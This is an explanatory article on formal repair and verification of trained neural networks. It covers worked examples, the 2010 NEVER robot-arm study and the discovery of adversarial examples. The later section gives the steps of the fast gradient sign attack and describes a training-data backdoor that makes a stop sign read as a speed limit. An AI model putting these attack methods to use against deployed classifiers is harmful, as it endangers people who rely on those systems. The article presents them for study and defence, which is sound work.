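# Formal repair of trained neural networks and the calls for verifiable AI

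## What it means to repair a trained neural network

Formal repair changes a trained neural network so that it provably meets a stated requirement. The requirement may cover a few inputs that the network got wrong, or every input in a continuous range. The idea dates from 2010 and belongs to formal methods, the part of computer science that proves mathematically how programs behave. Researchers have mostly tested it on networks of modest size, such as those that advise pilots on avoiding collisions or classify small images. Much of the justification for it comes from public calls for AI that people can explain and verify. Its two obstacles are the size of modern networks and adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the network get them wrong.

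### A network small enough to work by hand

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each node in a layer multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and in most layers applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. Training sets them by gradient descent, in which a program starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts all of them slightly in the direction that reduces the error on a collection of examples.

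A very common non-linear function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Two ReLUs are enough for a network that already shows much of what is difficult about repair:

f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x from 0 to 3.

This network has one input, one output and a hidden layer of two nodes. Its inner weights are 2 and 1, with a constant of −1 in the second node, and its output weights are 1 and −1, the signs in front of the two ReLUs. The second ReLU gives zero until x reaches 1, so f(x) = 2x for x between 0 and 1. Beyond that, f(x) = 2x − (x − 1) = x + 1. The graph rises from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1, then less steeply to 4 at x = 3.

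The stretches from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 3 are linear regions, sets of inputs on which the same ReLUs are active, so the network behaves as one linear function. Every ReLU network is a continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces, and *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) recalls the converse, that a ReLU network can represent any such function. When a network has many inputs, the regions are polytopes, many-dimensional shapes with flat faces, and in the worst case their number grows exponentially with the size of the network.

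### Stating a requirement and checking it

A programmer can prove that a program computes factorials because mathematics defines the factorial, but nobody has a mathematical definition of a picture of a cat. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) concludes that full correctness is an unrealistic goal for most networks and that proofs have to aim at narrower properties. A specification defines such a property by stating precisely which outputs are allowed for which inputs. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter write a specification as a set of inputs and a set of outputs. A network meets the specification if every input in the first set produces an output in the second.

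One of Albarghouthi's examples comes from a collision-avoidance network that scores each possible manoeuvre and picks the one with the lowest score. The score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500 whenever the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and slow (a speed of at most 60) and the network's own aircraft is fast (at least 1,145). For f, suppose we require that f(x) ≤ 3.5 for every x from 0 to 3. Both are region specifications, since they cover infinitely many inputs. A point specification covers a finite list of inputs, such as the single requirement that f(3) ≤ 3.5.

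Verification means proving that a network meets its specification or finding an input on which it does not, called a counterexample. The network f fails its specification because every x above 2.5 is a counterexample. For example, f(3) = 4.

For a network too large to check on a graph, one option is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. The solver checks whether any x between 0 and 3 violates the requirement by giving f(x) > 3.5. Each ReLU is encoded as a choice between two cases: either the input is at least zero and the output equals it, or the input is at most zero and the output is zero. If no combination of cases allows such an x, the requirement holds. Within each combination everything is linear, so finding the largest output is a linear program, a problem of maximising or minimising a linear quantity under linear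 constraints, which computers solve efficiently. A linear function on an interval reaches its maximum at an end, so for f it is enough to compare the values at x = 0, 1 and 3, which are 0, 2 and 4. The largest is above 3.5, so f violates the requirement.

Checking every combination is hard because the number of combinations can double with each additional ReLU. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear programs, to handle ReLUs directly. Albarghouthi attributes the gain to putting off the splitting into cases for as long as possible. Even so, according to Albarghouthi, exact methods had reached networks of only about a hundred thousand ReLUs by 2021.

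Over-approximation takes less computation. It replaces the network with a simplified description that includes every output the network can give and possibly some that it cannot. The crudest version bounds each term separately. For x from 0 to 3, ReLU(2x) lies between 0 and 6 and ReLU(x − 1) between 0 and 2, so their difference, f(x), lies between −2 and 6. The true range is 0 to 4. The upper bound of 6 is too high because it combines the first term's value at x = 3 with a value of zero for the second, which occurs only when x is at most 1. If the requirement were f(x) ≤ 5, the network would satisfy it, but the range −2 to 6 could neither prove nor disprove this.

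Splitting the input range into smaller pieces tightens the bounds. On the pieces from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, the same arithmetic gives upper bounds of 2, 4 and 5, which proves f(x) ≤ 5 but takes three calculations instead of one. With many inputs, the number of pieces quickly becomes unmanageable. This matters for repair as well as for checking, because a repair can be correct even when the available method of proof is too coarse to show it.

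### The repair problem

Repairing a network N that violates a specification means finding a network N′ that meets the specification and otherwise stays close to N. *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) made this definition exact for point specifications. It keeps the network's architecture fixed and minimises ‖N′ − N‖ subject to N′ meeting the specification. This distance measures how far the weights have moved, for example as the sum of the absolute changes or as the largest single one.

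The aim of keeping a repair small is to preserve what already works. In *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, Refaeli and Katz (2021) assume that the original network is mostly correct, and expect a minimal change to preserve as much as possible of its behaviour on other inputs. In their toy network, the smallest fix within one layer has size 2.21, and a fix spread over two layers has size 2.11. They prefer the two-layer fix, reasoning that it affects the network's behaviour less.

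The function f is a counterexample to that inference. Changing the output weight from −1 to −1.25 repairs f. For x above 1, the function becomes 0.75x + 1.25, which equals 3.5 at x = 3, and for x ≤ 1 nothing changes. Changing the inner weight from 2 to 11/6 also repairs f and is a smaller change in the weight, but it alters every output for x above 0. The table lists two more single-weight repairs.

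| Change to f | Size of weight change | Outputs altered | f(1) | f(2) | f(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | None | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Output weight −1 to −1.25 | 0.25 | x above 1 | 2 | 2.75 | 3.5 |
| Inner weight 2 to 11/6 | 0.17 | x above 0 | 1.83 | 2.67 | 3.5 |
| Inner weight 1 to 7/6 | 0.17 | x above 6/7 | 1.83 | 2.67 | 3.5 |
| Output weight 1 to 11/12 | 0.08 | x above 0 | 1.83 | 2.67 | 3.5 |

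The largest weight change in the table changes the function least. The 11/6 repair moves the output further than the −1.25 repair does everywhere between 0 and 3. The changes to 11/6 and to 11/12 produce exactly the same function, although one is twice the size of the other. Minimising the change in weights therefore does not minimise the change in behaviour, which is Fu and Li's main complaint about earlier methods. They argue that restricting a repair to a few weights or one layer does not limit how far the network's outputs move, and that a single changed weight can affect outputs everywhere.

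(Behaviour needs a measure too. Fu and Li use the largest gap between the old and the new output over all inputs. By that measure all four repairs of f tie at 0.5, since any repair has to bring f(3) down by at least that much. Counting how many inputs change, or averaging the gap over the whole range, puts the −1.25 repair ahead.)

Many methods minimise the change in weights, mostly because the minimum can be computed. If only the output weights of f can change, by amounts a and b, then f(3) becomes 4 + 6a + 2b, which is linear in the unknowns. The output at x = 1 becomes 2 + 2a. Requiring both outputs to be at most 3.5 covers the infinitely many inputs, because the bend stays at x = 1 and the function is linear on either side of it. The smallest repair is therefore the solution of a linear program. Minimising the total change |a| + |b| gives a = −1/12 and b = 0, the last row of the table.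 This repair is provably minimal in weights, but it still changes the output at every x above 0.

If the inner weights can change as well, even this convenience is lost. Goldberger and colleagues wrote out the outputs of a toy network with eight adjustable weights, and the unknowns ended up inside ReLUs and multiplied by one another. An inner weight also affects both the slopes of the function and the boundaries of its linear regions. Raising the inner weight 1 of f to 7/6 flattens the slope on the right from 1 to 5/6 and shifts the bend between regions from x = 1 to x = 6/7. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, call this coupling and say it makes direct repair computationally infeasible. They instead use a "decoupled" network, which has separate sets of weights for the slopes and the boundaries.

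### Retraining, fine-tuning and filtering

The obvious way to fix a faulty network is to retrain it on the original training examples plus the inputs it got wrong, paired with correct answers. Sotoudeh and Thakur object that retraining can be slow, that the original examples may be private, deleted or lost, and that the new network may differ from the old one in arbitrary ways, including new errors. Retraining SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters and small by current standards, took days or weeks on the hardware of the time.

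Fine-tuning is further training of the existing network on a small set of new examples. It takes less computation and does not need the old data, but nothing makes the network keep its earlier behaviour. On f, one step of gradient descent on the single example x = 3, with 3.5 as the target, changes all five parameters, most of all the output weight 1, and so changes the output for every x above 0. With small steps, f(3) approaches 3.5 from above and is still slightly above it whenever training stops. A target of 3.4 avoids this, and evaluating the network at x = 3 then confirms the fix for that input but not for any other.

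Neither procedure comes with a proof about a region. Running a verifier on the finished network may produce one, and that proof is as good as any other. But success depends on luck and on settings such as the learning rate (the size of each step), and failure teaches little, because gradient descent, unlike linear programming, cannot show that no better solution exists. Sotoudeh and Thakur used linear programming to try to correct SqueezeNet on 752 photographs by changing one layer at a time. They found a repair in seven of ten layers, ran out of time on one, and proved that no repair of the kind they allowed exists in the other two.

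An output filter corrects a network's outputs without changing the network. For f, it would replace any output above 3.5 with 3.5. The proof is immediate, and every output for x up to 2.5 stays the same, which none of the repairs in the table achieves. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll et al., 2022) surveys more elaborate methods of this kind, including monitors that supervise an opaque model while it runs and verified controllers called safety shields. A filter works when the fault can be detected at run time and an acceptable substitute is available. The fault in f can be detected from the output alone, but when SqueezeNet labelled a photograph of a fox squirrel "sea lion" with 99% confidence, nothing in the output showed that the label was wrong. The proof also applies only to the network and filter together, so a copy of the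 network without the filter still has the original faults.

A filter is hard to distinguish from a repair, however. The filtered version of f, f(x) − ReLU(f(x) − 3.5), is itself a larger ReLU network. Fu and Li sort repair methods into retraining and fine-tuning, direct changes to weights, and extensions of the network's structure. This filter would count as an extension. *PRUNE* (2025) uses the same division and calls the extensions patches.

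The word "repair" does not by itself imply a proof. Wörmann and colleagues list several repair methods that give no guarantee. One of them, Arachne, searches for better values for the weights that seem responsible for a failure, but does not prove that the result is correct. A guarantee may also cover only particular inputs. *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2020) distinguishes making a network behave correctly on particular inputs from making it always satisfy a property, and notes that earlier methods had not achieved the second. Guarantees are still often missing. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) justify a new method by noting that existing repairs for discrimination work mainly through data and often lack provable guarantees. From here on, "provable repair" means a change to a trained network that comes with a proof that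 the result meets the specification.

### Four demands on a repair

Sotoudeh and Thakur set four requirements for a repair. It must correct the network's behavior on the faulty inputs (efficacy), extend the correction to similar inputs (generalization), leave behavior on dissimilar inputs unchanged (locality), and take a reasonable amount of computation (efficiency).

A provable method meets the first demand by construction. Meeting the second is less certain if the specification lists only points. Suppose the only known fault of f is at x = 2.75, where the output is 3.75. Changing the output weight from −1 to −8/7 lowers that output to exactly 3.5 and also fixes every input between 2.5 and 2.75. But f(3) is then 26/7, about 3.71, and the inputs above 2.75 remain faulty. Fu and Li observe that an input which violates a bound on the output almost always has infinitely many faulty neighbours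 in the same linear region. A region specification removes the doubt, provided the relevant region is known.

Fu and Li also list completeness as a criterion, meaning that the method finds a repair whenever one exists. They divide locality into separate criteria. Regions that do not border the repaired one should keep exactly the same outputs, and neighbouring regions that were correct should remain correct.

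Researchers mostly measure locality by drawdown, the accuracy that a network loses after repair on a set of inputs unlike the repaired ones. In the SqueezeNet experiment, the 752 photographs came from a collection that image classifiers commonly get wrong. The original network labelled only 18.6% of them correctly, against 93.6% of ordinary photographs from the same nine classes. Provable repair corrected the network on all 752 in eight and a half minutes, with a drawdown of 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning also got them all right, but under the two settings tried it took between 82 and 153 minutes, with a drawdown of 15.4 or 13.4 points. A more cautious fine-tuning, which changed one layer and stopped early, lost no accuracy on ordinary photographs but got at most 19.4% of the 752 right.

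These figures make provable repair look somewhat better than it is. The 5.3 points are the drawdown for the layer that lost least, but in practice someone repairing a network has to choose a layer without first testing it on the photographs used for scoring. Drawdown was much higher for some of the early layers. Still, the cautious fine-tuning shows why no single requirement is enough, because a network that hardly changes has almost no drawdown but is also hardly repaired.

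The drawdown of 5.3 points is also a measurement, on about 500 photographs, whereas the correctness of the 752 is proved. The change in weights is also proved to be minimal, but as f shows, this does not limit how much the outputs change on other inputs. A proof covers only what the specification states. Setting both output weights of f to zero makes the network output 0 for every input, which satisfies the requirement f(x) ≤ 3.5. The −1.25 repair is far more sensible, but its proof covers inputs only up to x = 3, and at x = 3.1 the output is already 3.575.

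Larger specifications are limited in the same way. A proof that an image keeps its label when every pixel gets up to 10% brighter or darker doesn't cover the same image rotated by a few degrees. Albarghouthi and others in the field hold that writing the right specification is harder than verifying it. Albarghouthi also points out two other gaps. A proof about a network in a car leaves out the cameras and steering software connected to it, and most proofs assume exact real numbers, while computers round. A computer can store −1.25 exactly but has to round 11/6, so a proof of the 11/6 repair is, strictly, about a slightly different network from the one that runs.

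## 2010: a robot-arm network is checked, retrained and checked again

The first repair of this kind came out of industrial safety engineering, several years before the public calls for verifiable AI. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) observed that, with few exceptions, industry used neural networks only where safety requirements were lowest. They thought the main reason was that nobody had an effective way to rule out a dangerous output.

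These requirements come from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. It defines four safety integrity levels, with the highest for functions that must be most reliable. Sovrano and Masetti (2022) write in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* that the standard advises against AI from level 2 upwards, because AI makes it harder to achieve predictable behaviour and a design that engineers can verify and test. In *Functional Safety*, Lundteigen (2026) interprets the current edition, from 2010, as not permitting AI at all. One of Lundteigen's reasons is that a trained system has no explicit specification, only the one implicit in its training data. Engineers raised similar objections to ordinary software in the 1980s, when it began to replace electrical relays in safety systems. The first edition of IEC 61508,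 published in 1998, came out of the effort to find safe ways to use such software.

Pulina and Tacchella gave their network an explicit region specification. They call a network safe if its output stays within fixed bounds for every possible input. Such bounds could describe the reach of a robot arm, the share of an ingredient in a mixture or the dose of a drug.

### An accurate network with unsafe outputs

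Pulina and Tacchella's test case was the PUMA 500, an industrial robot arm with six rotating joints. The network takes the six joint angles and predicts one coordinate of the hand's position. They used a simulator to produce 141 training examples, all with that coordinate between −0.35 and 0.35 metres, the range they considered safe. They required that the network never predict a value outside this range.

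The network has three hidden nodes and so only 25 parameters (18 weights on the inputs, three on the hidden nodes' outputs, and four constants). Its hidden nodes use not the ReLU but the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−r)), a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Training took 0.64 seconds.

The network did well on the usual test. Pulina and Tacchella left out one example at a time, trained the network on the other 140 and compared its prediction for the missing example with the true position. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.024 metres and the largest was 0.123 metres. But verification found joint angles for which the trained network predicted a position more than 0.55 metres from the centre, at least 0.2 metres outside the range that contained every training example.

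The two results are compatible because 141 examples cover very little of a six-dimensional space. Six joints with just three settings each have 729 combinations. Testing on left-out examples also measures error only at inputs like those in the training data, whereas the specification covers every combination of angles the network accepts.

### How the tool checks the network

Pulina and Tacchella built a tool called NEVER (for Neural networks Verifier) around HySAT, an SMT solver. Such a solver could handle ReLUs directly, but the logistic curve has no straight segments, so NEVER covers it with boxes of width p. The curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, so a box of height p/4 is always tall enough to contain the part of the curve it covers.

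With p = 0.5, for example, each box is 0.125 high. For a node whose input lies between 1 and 1.5, the box allows any output from 0.731 to 0.856, while the true output never exceeds 0.818. Replacing the curve with boxes in all three hidden nodes gives an over-approximation of the network, so a proof that the simplified network meets the requirement also holds for the real one. But the simplified network may break the requirement on an input that the real network handles correctly. Pulina and Tacchella call such an input a spurious counterexample.

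The check is a loop:

1. NEVER builds the simplified network, starting with p = 0.5.
2. HySAT searches for an input on which the simplified network can leave the allowed range. If there is none, the real network is safe and the loop ends.
3. Otherwise HySAT returns a small interval for each joint angle. NEVER runs the real network on the midpoints of these intervals. If the output really is out of range, the network is unsafe and the loop ends.
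4. If the output is within the range, the counterexample is spurious. NEVER divides p by 1.1, which makes the boxes narrower, and returns to step 1.

NEVER took about two seconds to find a real counterexample to the required range of ±0.35 metres. Pulina and Tacchella then widened the range until a proof succeeded. They found real counterexamples for ±0.45 and ±0.55, and the tightest range they could prove was ±0.575, after 11 rounds and about six seconds. That range is a disappointing 64% wider than required, but the boxes added little to it. The real network exceeds 0.55, so a perfect verifier could have improved the bound by less than 0.025 metres.

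Starting with narrow boxes would avoid most spurious counterexamples, but it takes far more computation. Pulina and Tacchella measured the difference on the much easier range of ±0.65, which they could prove with the coarsest boxes. They repeated the check with boxes ten and then a hundred times narrower. The variables and clauses in the table describe the size of the logical problem inside HySAT.

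| Box width p | Variables | Clauses | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 599 | 2,501 | 0.13 seconds |
| 0.05 | 5,273 | 29,322 | 30.26 seconds |
| 0.005 | 50,774 | 443,400 | 96,116 seconds (about 27 hours) |

All three checks had the same result. The number of variables grew roughly in proportion to the number of boxes, but the time taken grew more than 200-fold and then more than 3,000-fold. This is probably because the solver may have to consider combinations of boxes, one for each hidden node. Even in this small network, with three hidden nodes, ten times as many boxes per node means a thousand times as many combinations. This was the first evidence of how much longer it takes to verify a neural network as precision increases.

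### Retraining on spurious counterexamples

Repair in NEVER means adding spurious counterexamples to the training data and training a new network. A spurious counterexample is an input on which the network would break the requirement if its response were slightly less precise. Pulina and Tacchella guessed that such an input is often a weak spot of the real network too.

A training example also needs a correct answer, which the simulator could supply here. The first spurious counterexample from the check of ±0.575 was a set of joint angles for which the network predicted 0.484 metres, when the true position was 0.17. The prediction counted as spurious only because it lay inside ±0.575, and it was a real fault under the original limit of 0.35. Pulina and Tacchella added this one example, with its true position, to the training data and trained a new network, for which NEVER could prove ±0.4.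 They added a second spurious counterexample in the same way and reached ±0.355.

To test whether any extra example would have helped as much, they trained ten more networks in each round, giving each a randomly chosen input, again with its true position, instead of the counterexample.

| Training data | Tightest range proved (metres) |
|---|---|
| 141 original examples | ±0.575 |
| Original plus one spurious counterexample | ±0.4 |
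| Original plus one random input (ten networks) | ±0.47 to ±0.6 |
| Original plus two spurious counterexamples | ±0.355 |
| Original plus one spurious counterexample and one random input (ten networks) | ±0.4 to ±0.56 |

In both rounds, the network trained on the counterexample did better than the other ten. If the choice of example made no difference, the chance of coming first out of eleven twice in a row would be 1 in 121, so the effect is probably real, at least for this arm and this small network. Pulina and Tacchella acknowledged that they had no theory to explain it. They also never proved any network safe for ±0.35, the range they had set out to guarantee, and the best one missed it by half a centimetre.

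The simulator makes this experiment easier than most real cases. Kuper (2016), in *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”*, finds the choice of task odd, because anyone who knows the joint angles can calculate the hand's position exactly by adding vectors, without a neural network. Pulina and Tacchella acknowledge that networks are useful precisely when the function they approximate is unknown, and the correct answers must then come from another source. *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (2024) raises the same objection to repair by retraining, since labelling the counterexamples may require collecting more data.

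Pulina and Tacchella automated the repair so that it no longer needed the simulator. When NEVER finds a spurious counterexample, it runs the current network on that input, adds the input to the training data with the network's output as the target, trains a new network and narrows the boxes. They justified this on the grounds that the network already approximates the true function well. This version proved ±0.45 in the third round, after about three seconds, mostly spent on training. It failed for ±0.425 and every tighter bound they tried.

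The evidence for the automatic version is much weaker. On the first counterexample, the network's output was wrong by 0.31 metres, about 13 times its typical error, so using that output as the correct answer would have trained the next network to repeat the mistake. The improvement to ±0.45 is also hard to distinguish from luck, because one of the ten networks trained with a random input had reached ±0.47, and the automatic loop makes a new attempt each round and stops at the first success. Pulina and Tacchella report no comparison with random inputs for this version.

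Pulina and Tacchella tested whether the boxes need to shrink during repair. With p fixed at 0.5, the loop still proved the ±0.45 bound, but it took 36 rounds and 59 seconds. By then it had added examples equal to about a quarter of the original data. They warn that this creates a high risk of overfitting, in which a network matches its training examples closely but does badly on other inputs.

### Where the guarantee comes from

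Pulina and Tacchella found that a proof about the old network does not carry over to the retrained one. In some cases, after they added a single example and retrained, NEVER could no longer confirm a range it had proved before.

The loop therefore checks every new network from the beginning, and the guarantee comes entirely from the last check. Retraining on the counterexamples only makes the next network more likely to pass.

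Pulina and Tacchella took the word "repair" from Gordon's *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), which describes a similar cycle for software agents that learn. In one example, a pair of planetary rovers pass samples to a lander. Each rover follows a plan with a finite number of states and rules for moving between them. A program verifies the plans before the mission and after every change the rovers learn. A plan that fails needs repair, but Gordon left the method of repair to future research. Gordon also proved that certain kinds of change can never break certain properties, so those properties need no new check after such changes. Pulina and Tacchella could not use these results because their networks have continuous inputs and no states. With no class of changes known to be safe, NEVER had to repeat the whole check after each retraining.

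The automatic loop retrains only on spurious counterexamples and stops as soon as it finds a real one. It uses the network's own outputs as training targets, so retraining on a real counterexample would teach the next network to produce the forbidden output. A user whose network has a confirmed fault therefore gets the input that triggers it but no repaired network. Pulina and Tacchella also did not prove that the loop always ends. Boetius and colleagues later proved results on this question for loops of this general kind.

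A successful proof shows only that the predictions stay within a set range. Kuper points out that an output filter could also guarantee this. The filter would change the faulty prediction of 0.484 to 0.35, which is still 0.18 metres from the true position. Retraining with true answers can bring the prediction closer to the truth, but the proof does not guarantee that it will.

### A first result on a very small network

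*Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, a 2018 survey by Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, describes the 2010 work as the first automated verification of a neural network and the first repair triggered by verification. Pulina and Tacchella co-wrote the survey, so they are partly judging their own work. The survey credits Zakrzewski with an earlier attempt, in 2001, to give formal guarantees about a network's accuracy, but classes it as mathematical analysis rather than an algorithm for checking networks. It also says that the main weakness of the early methods was that they could handle only a few tens of activation functions such as the logistic curve.

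Training time also limits the size of networks that can be repaired. Kuper notes that retraining the network in every round is practical when training takes under a second, but hard to imagine when it takes days or weeks. Checking such large networks would still be useful if the solver could handle them.

The tool's later history fits this assessment. Ten years later, *NeVer 2.0* (Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella, 2020) presented a prototype for deeper networks that still repaired them by retraining on counterexamples. *NeVer2* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2024) describes its successor, which offers design, training and verification, but repair is no longer among its listed functions. Verification had advanced a good deal by then. On benchmark networks with 30 to 768 nodes and a limit of 15 minutes per check, the new tool's exact mode settled 332 of 499 cases, and a leading rival, α,β-CROWN,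 settled 482.

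## 2013 to 2020: adversarial examples and public calls for explainable and verifiable AI

Safety engineers were the first to want proofs about neural networks. Leofante and colleagues trace the earliest attempts to avionics in the early 2000s, and Pulina and Tacchella had industrial standards in mind in 2010. Interest revived after researchers found that an image classifier with excellent test results could misclassify pictures altered in ways a person could not see. From 2016, public bodies and researchers also called for AI that people can explain or verify. In *Repair of Convolutional Neural Networks using Convex Optimization* (2019), Guidotti and Leofante attributed the growing interest in verification and repair to these calls, though the calls account for only part of it.

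### The discovery of adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make the network give it a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel within its allowed range of 0 to 1. The exact minimum is hard to compute, so they approximated it. The search succeeded for every image and network they tried. They made AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier of the time, label a series of randomly chosen photographs "ostrich" after changes that the eye can hardly detect. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

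Most of their measurements come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. One of their networks, with two hidden layers of 200 nodes, misclassified only 1.54% of unseen digits. An average change of 0.065 per pixel (root mean square) was enough to make it misclassify every image in its training set. Random noise of 0.1, a larger change, caused no errors in the same network. Even with noise of 1, which left the digits hardly readable, 51% of the answers were still correct.

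Szegedy and colleagues also tested the images altered for this network on another one, with layers of 100 nodes, which got 20.3% of them wrong. Some altered images even misled networks trained on a separate set of digits. An attacker can therefore prepare adversarial examples on one network and use them against another. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) point out in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* that this weakens the traditional safeguard of running several systems in parallel and taking a majority vote, because the same image may mislead most of them.

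Szegedy and colleagues also mixed adversarial examples into the training data, much as Pulina and Tacchella had done with spurious counterexamples. Their network's error on ordinary digits fell below 1.2%, compared with about 1.3% for the best conventionally trained network of that size. They did not prove that the new network had fewer adversarial examples.

### How many tiny changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as "pockets" of inputs that random sampling would hardly ever hit. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed a simpler explanation that applies even to a classifier with no hidden layers. An image has many pixels, and small changes to each can add up to a large change in the output.

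A simple image classifier might multiply each of the 784 pixels of a grey 28-by-28 image by a weight and add up the results, with a positive score meaning "7" and a negative score meaning "3". Suppose half the weights are 0.1, half are −0.1, and a picture of a 3 scores −2. Raising every pixel with a positive weight by 0.05 and lowering every pixel with a negative weight by 0.05 adds only 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 to the score per pixel, but 3.92 across all 784 pixels. The score becomes 1.92, so the classifier labels the 3 as a 7.

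Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down, the score typically moves by about 0.005 × √784 = 0.14. Turning the 3 into a 7 would take a shift more than 14 times as large, which practically never happens by chance. A network can therefore withstand heavy random noise and still fail on a much smaller, deliberately chosen change.

In general, changing each of n pixels by ε moves the score by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. An image ten times as wide and ten times as high has 78,400 pixels. If the weights stay the same size, changing each pixel by 0.0005 moves the score by the same 3.92. This change per pixel is smaller than 1/255, the finest difference in brightness that many image files record, so a classifier ought to ignore it. Weights that shrink as images grow would offset the effect, so the explanation depends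 on the weights staying the same size. The two-ReLU network f doesn't have this problem. It has one input and its slope never exceeds 2, so changing x by 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.02.

For a deep network, Goodfellow and colleagues used the same idea in the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label and θ the network's parameters. J is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. The method has four steps:

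1. Run the network on x and compute the loss.
2. Work backwards through the network to find ∇ₓJ, which lists how fast the loss rises or falls as each pixel gets brighter.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, +1 or −1.
4. Move every pixel by ε in that direction.

The attack uses almost the same calculation as training, but it adjusts the pixels to increase the loss instead of adjusting the parameters to reduce it. It needs only one backward pass (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). The same review gives a targeted version, which moves each pixel in the direction that reduces the loss for a particular wrong label t.

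For the linear classifier of 3s and 7s, the formula gives the change worked out above, and no other change of up to 0.05 per pixel moves the score further toward the wrong digit. For a ReLU network the formula is approximate, because the slopes change when the image moves into another linear region. Later attacks therefore repeat the step several times. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits this refinement to Kurakin and colleagues.

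The single step is crude but works well. Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.007 to change the answer of GoogLeNet, another photograph classifier, from "panda" to "gibbon". On MNIST they used an ε of 0.25, which makes a visible change but leaves the digits easy for people to read. A network of a type that misclassifies about 1% of ordinary digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites error rates of 63 to 69% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The method was still in use more than a decade later, for example in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025).

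### Why high test accuracy was no longer evidence of safety

As with the robot arm of 2010, a good test result covers only inputs that resemble the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s. It got 1.6% of ordinary digits wrong, and 99% of digits altered by one gradient sign step with ε = 0.25. The 1.6% is the error rate on images that nobody chose to cause errors, so it puts no limit on the error rate when someone does. They compared such classifiers to a "Potemkin village", which looks convincing only from the usual viewpoints.

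141 examples could easily have missed the joint angles where the robot arm's predictions were worst. But Szegedy and colleagues found failures very close to images that the network classified correctly, so collecting more ordinary images would not necessarily reveal them. Berghoff and colleagues, of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, describe another fault that tests miss. An attacker who can tamper with the training data may teach a classifier to read a stop sign as a speed limit of 100 whenever the sign has a yellow sticky note on it. The classifier still performs as expected on ordinary test images, which have no sticky notes.

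Goodfellow and colleagues trained against the attack by replacing half of the training loss with the loss on freshly altered images. The error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the average confidence in the remaining wrong answers was still 81.4%. Training with random noise of the same size made little difference, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. This fits the cancelling in the example above, since noise rarely points in the harmful direction.

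The 17.9% figure comes from a test with one attack. Berghoff and colleagues warn that attackers have repeatedly got round published defences by adapting to them. Even if one attack fails, a better one might still succeed. A proof, by contrast, covers every change of the stated kind, including those that no known attack would find.

Adversarial examples also gave researchers a convenient specification to prove, which is that every image within ε per pixel of a particular 3 keeps the label "3". This requirement, called local robustness, is a region specification. For the linear classifier above, the proof takes one line. No change of size ε can move the score by more than 0.1 × 784 × ε = 78.4ε, so a picture that scores −2 is safe for any ε below 2/78.4, or about 0.0255. A deep network has no such short proof and needs an SMT solver, an over-approximation or another verification method. Each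 proof covers only the images within ε of one picture, so each new picture needs its own proof.

### Calls for explanation

The best-known call of these years came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) invited research groups to join a four-year programme starting in May 2017. DARPA wanted users to understand AI systems, trust them only as far as they deserve and manage them effectively. One of its examples is an intelligence analyst who receives a recommendation from a data-analysis program and needs to know why it flagged a particular activity. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) specifies that this user knows the subject well but is not an expert in machine learning.

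DARPA suggested three approaches. Researchers could train deep networks whose internal features have a recognisable meaning. They could use models that are easier to read, such as lists of rules, though these tended to be less accurate. Or they could treat the network as a black box and fit a simpler model to its inputs and outputs. DARPA called this simpler model approximate, so an explanation based on it can be wrong about the network where the two differ.

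The programme was to judge explanations by their effect on people. An evaluator would have users do a task with the system's help, then measure the model's accuracy and how well the explanations helped users understand and manage it. DARPA also listed what an ideal explanation system could do, from explaining single decisions to letting the user find and correct mistakes. It thought most machine learning techniques of the time could not support correction. A year later, the programme manager still included "How do I correct an error?" in a list of user needs in Gunning (2017), *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. The technical part of the 2016 call does not ask for formal proofs.

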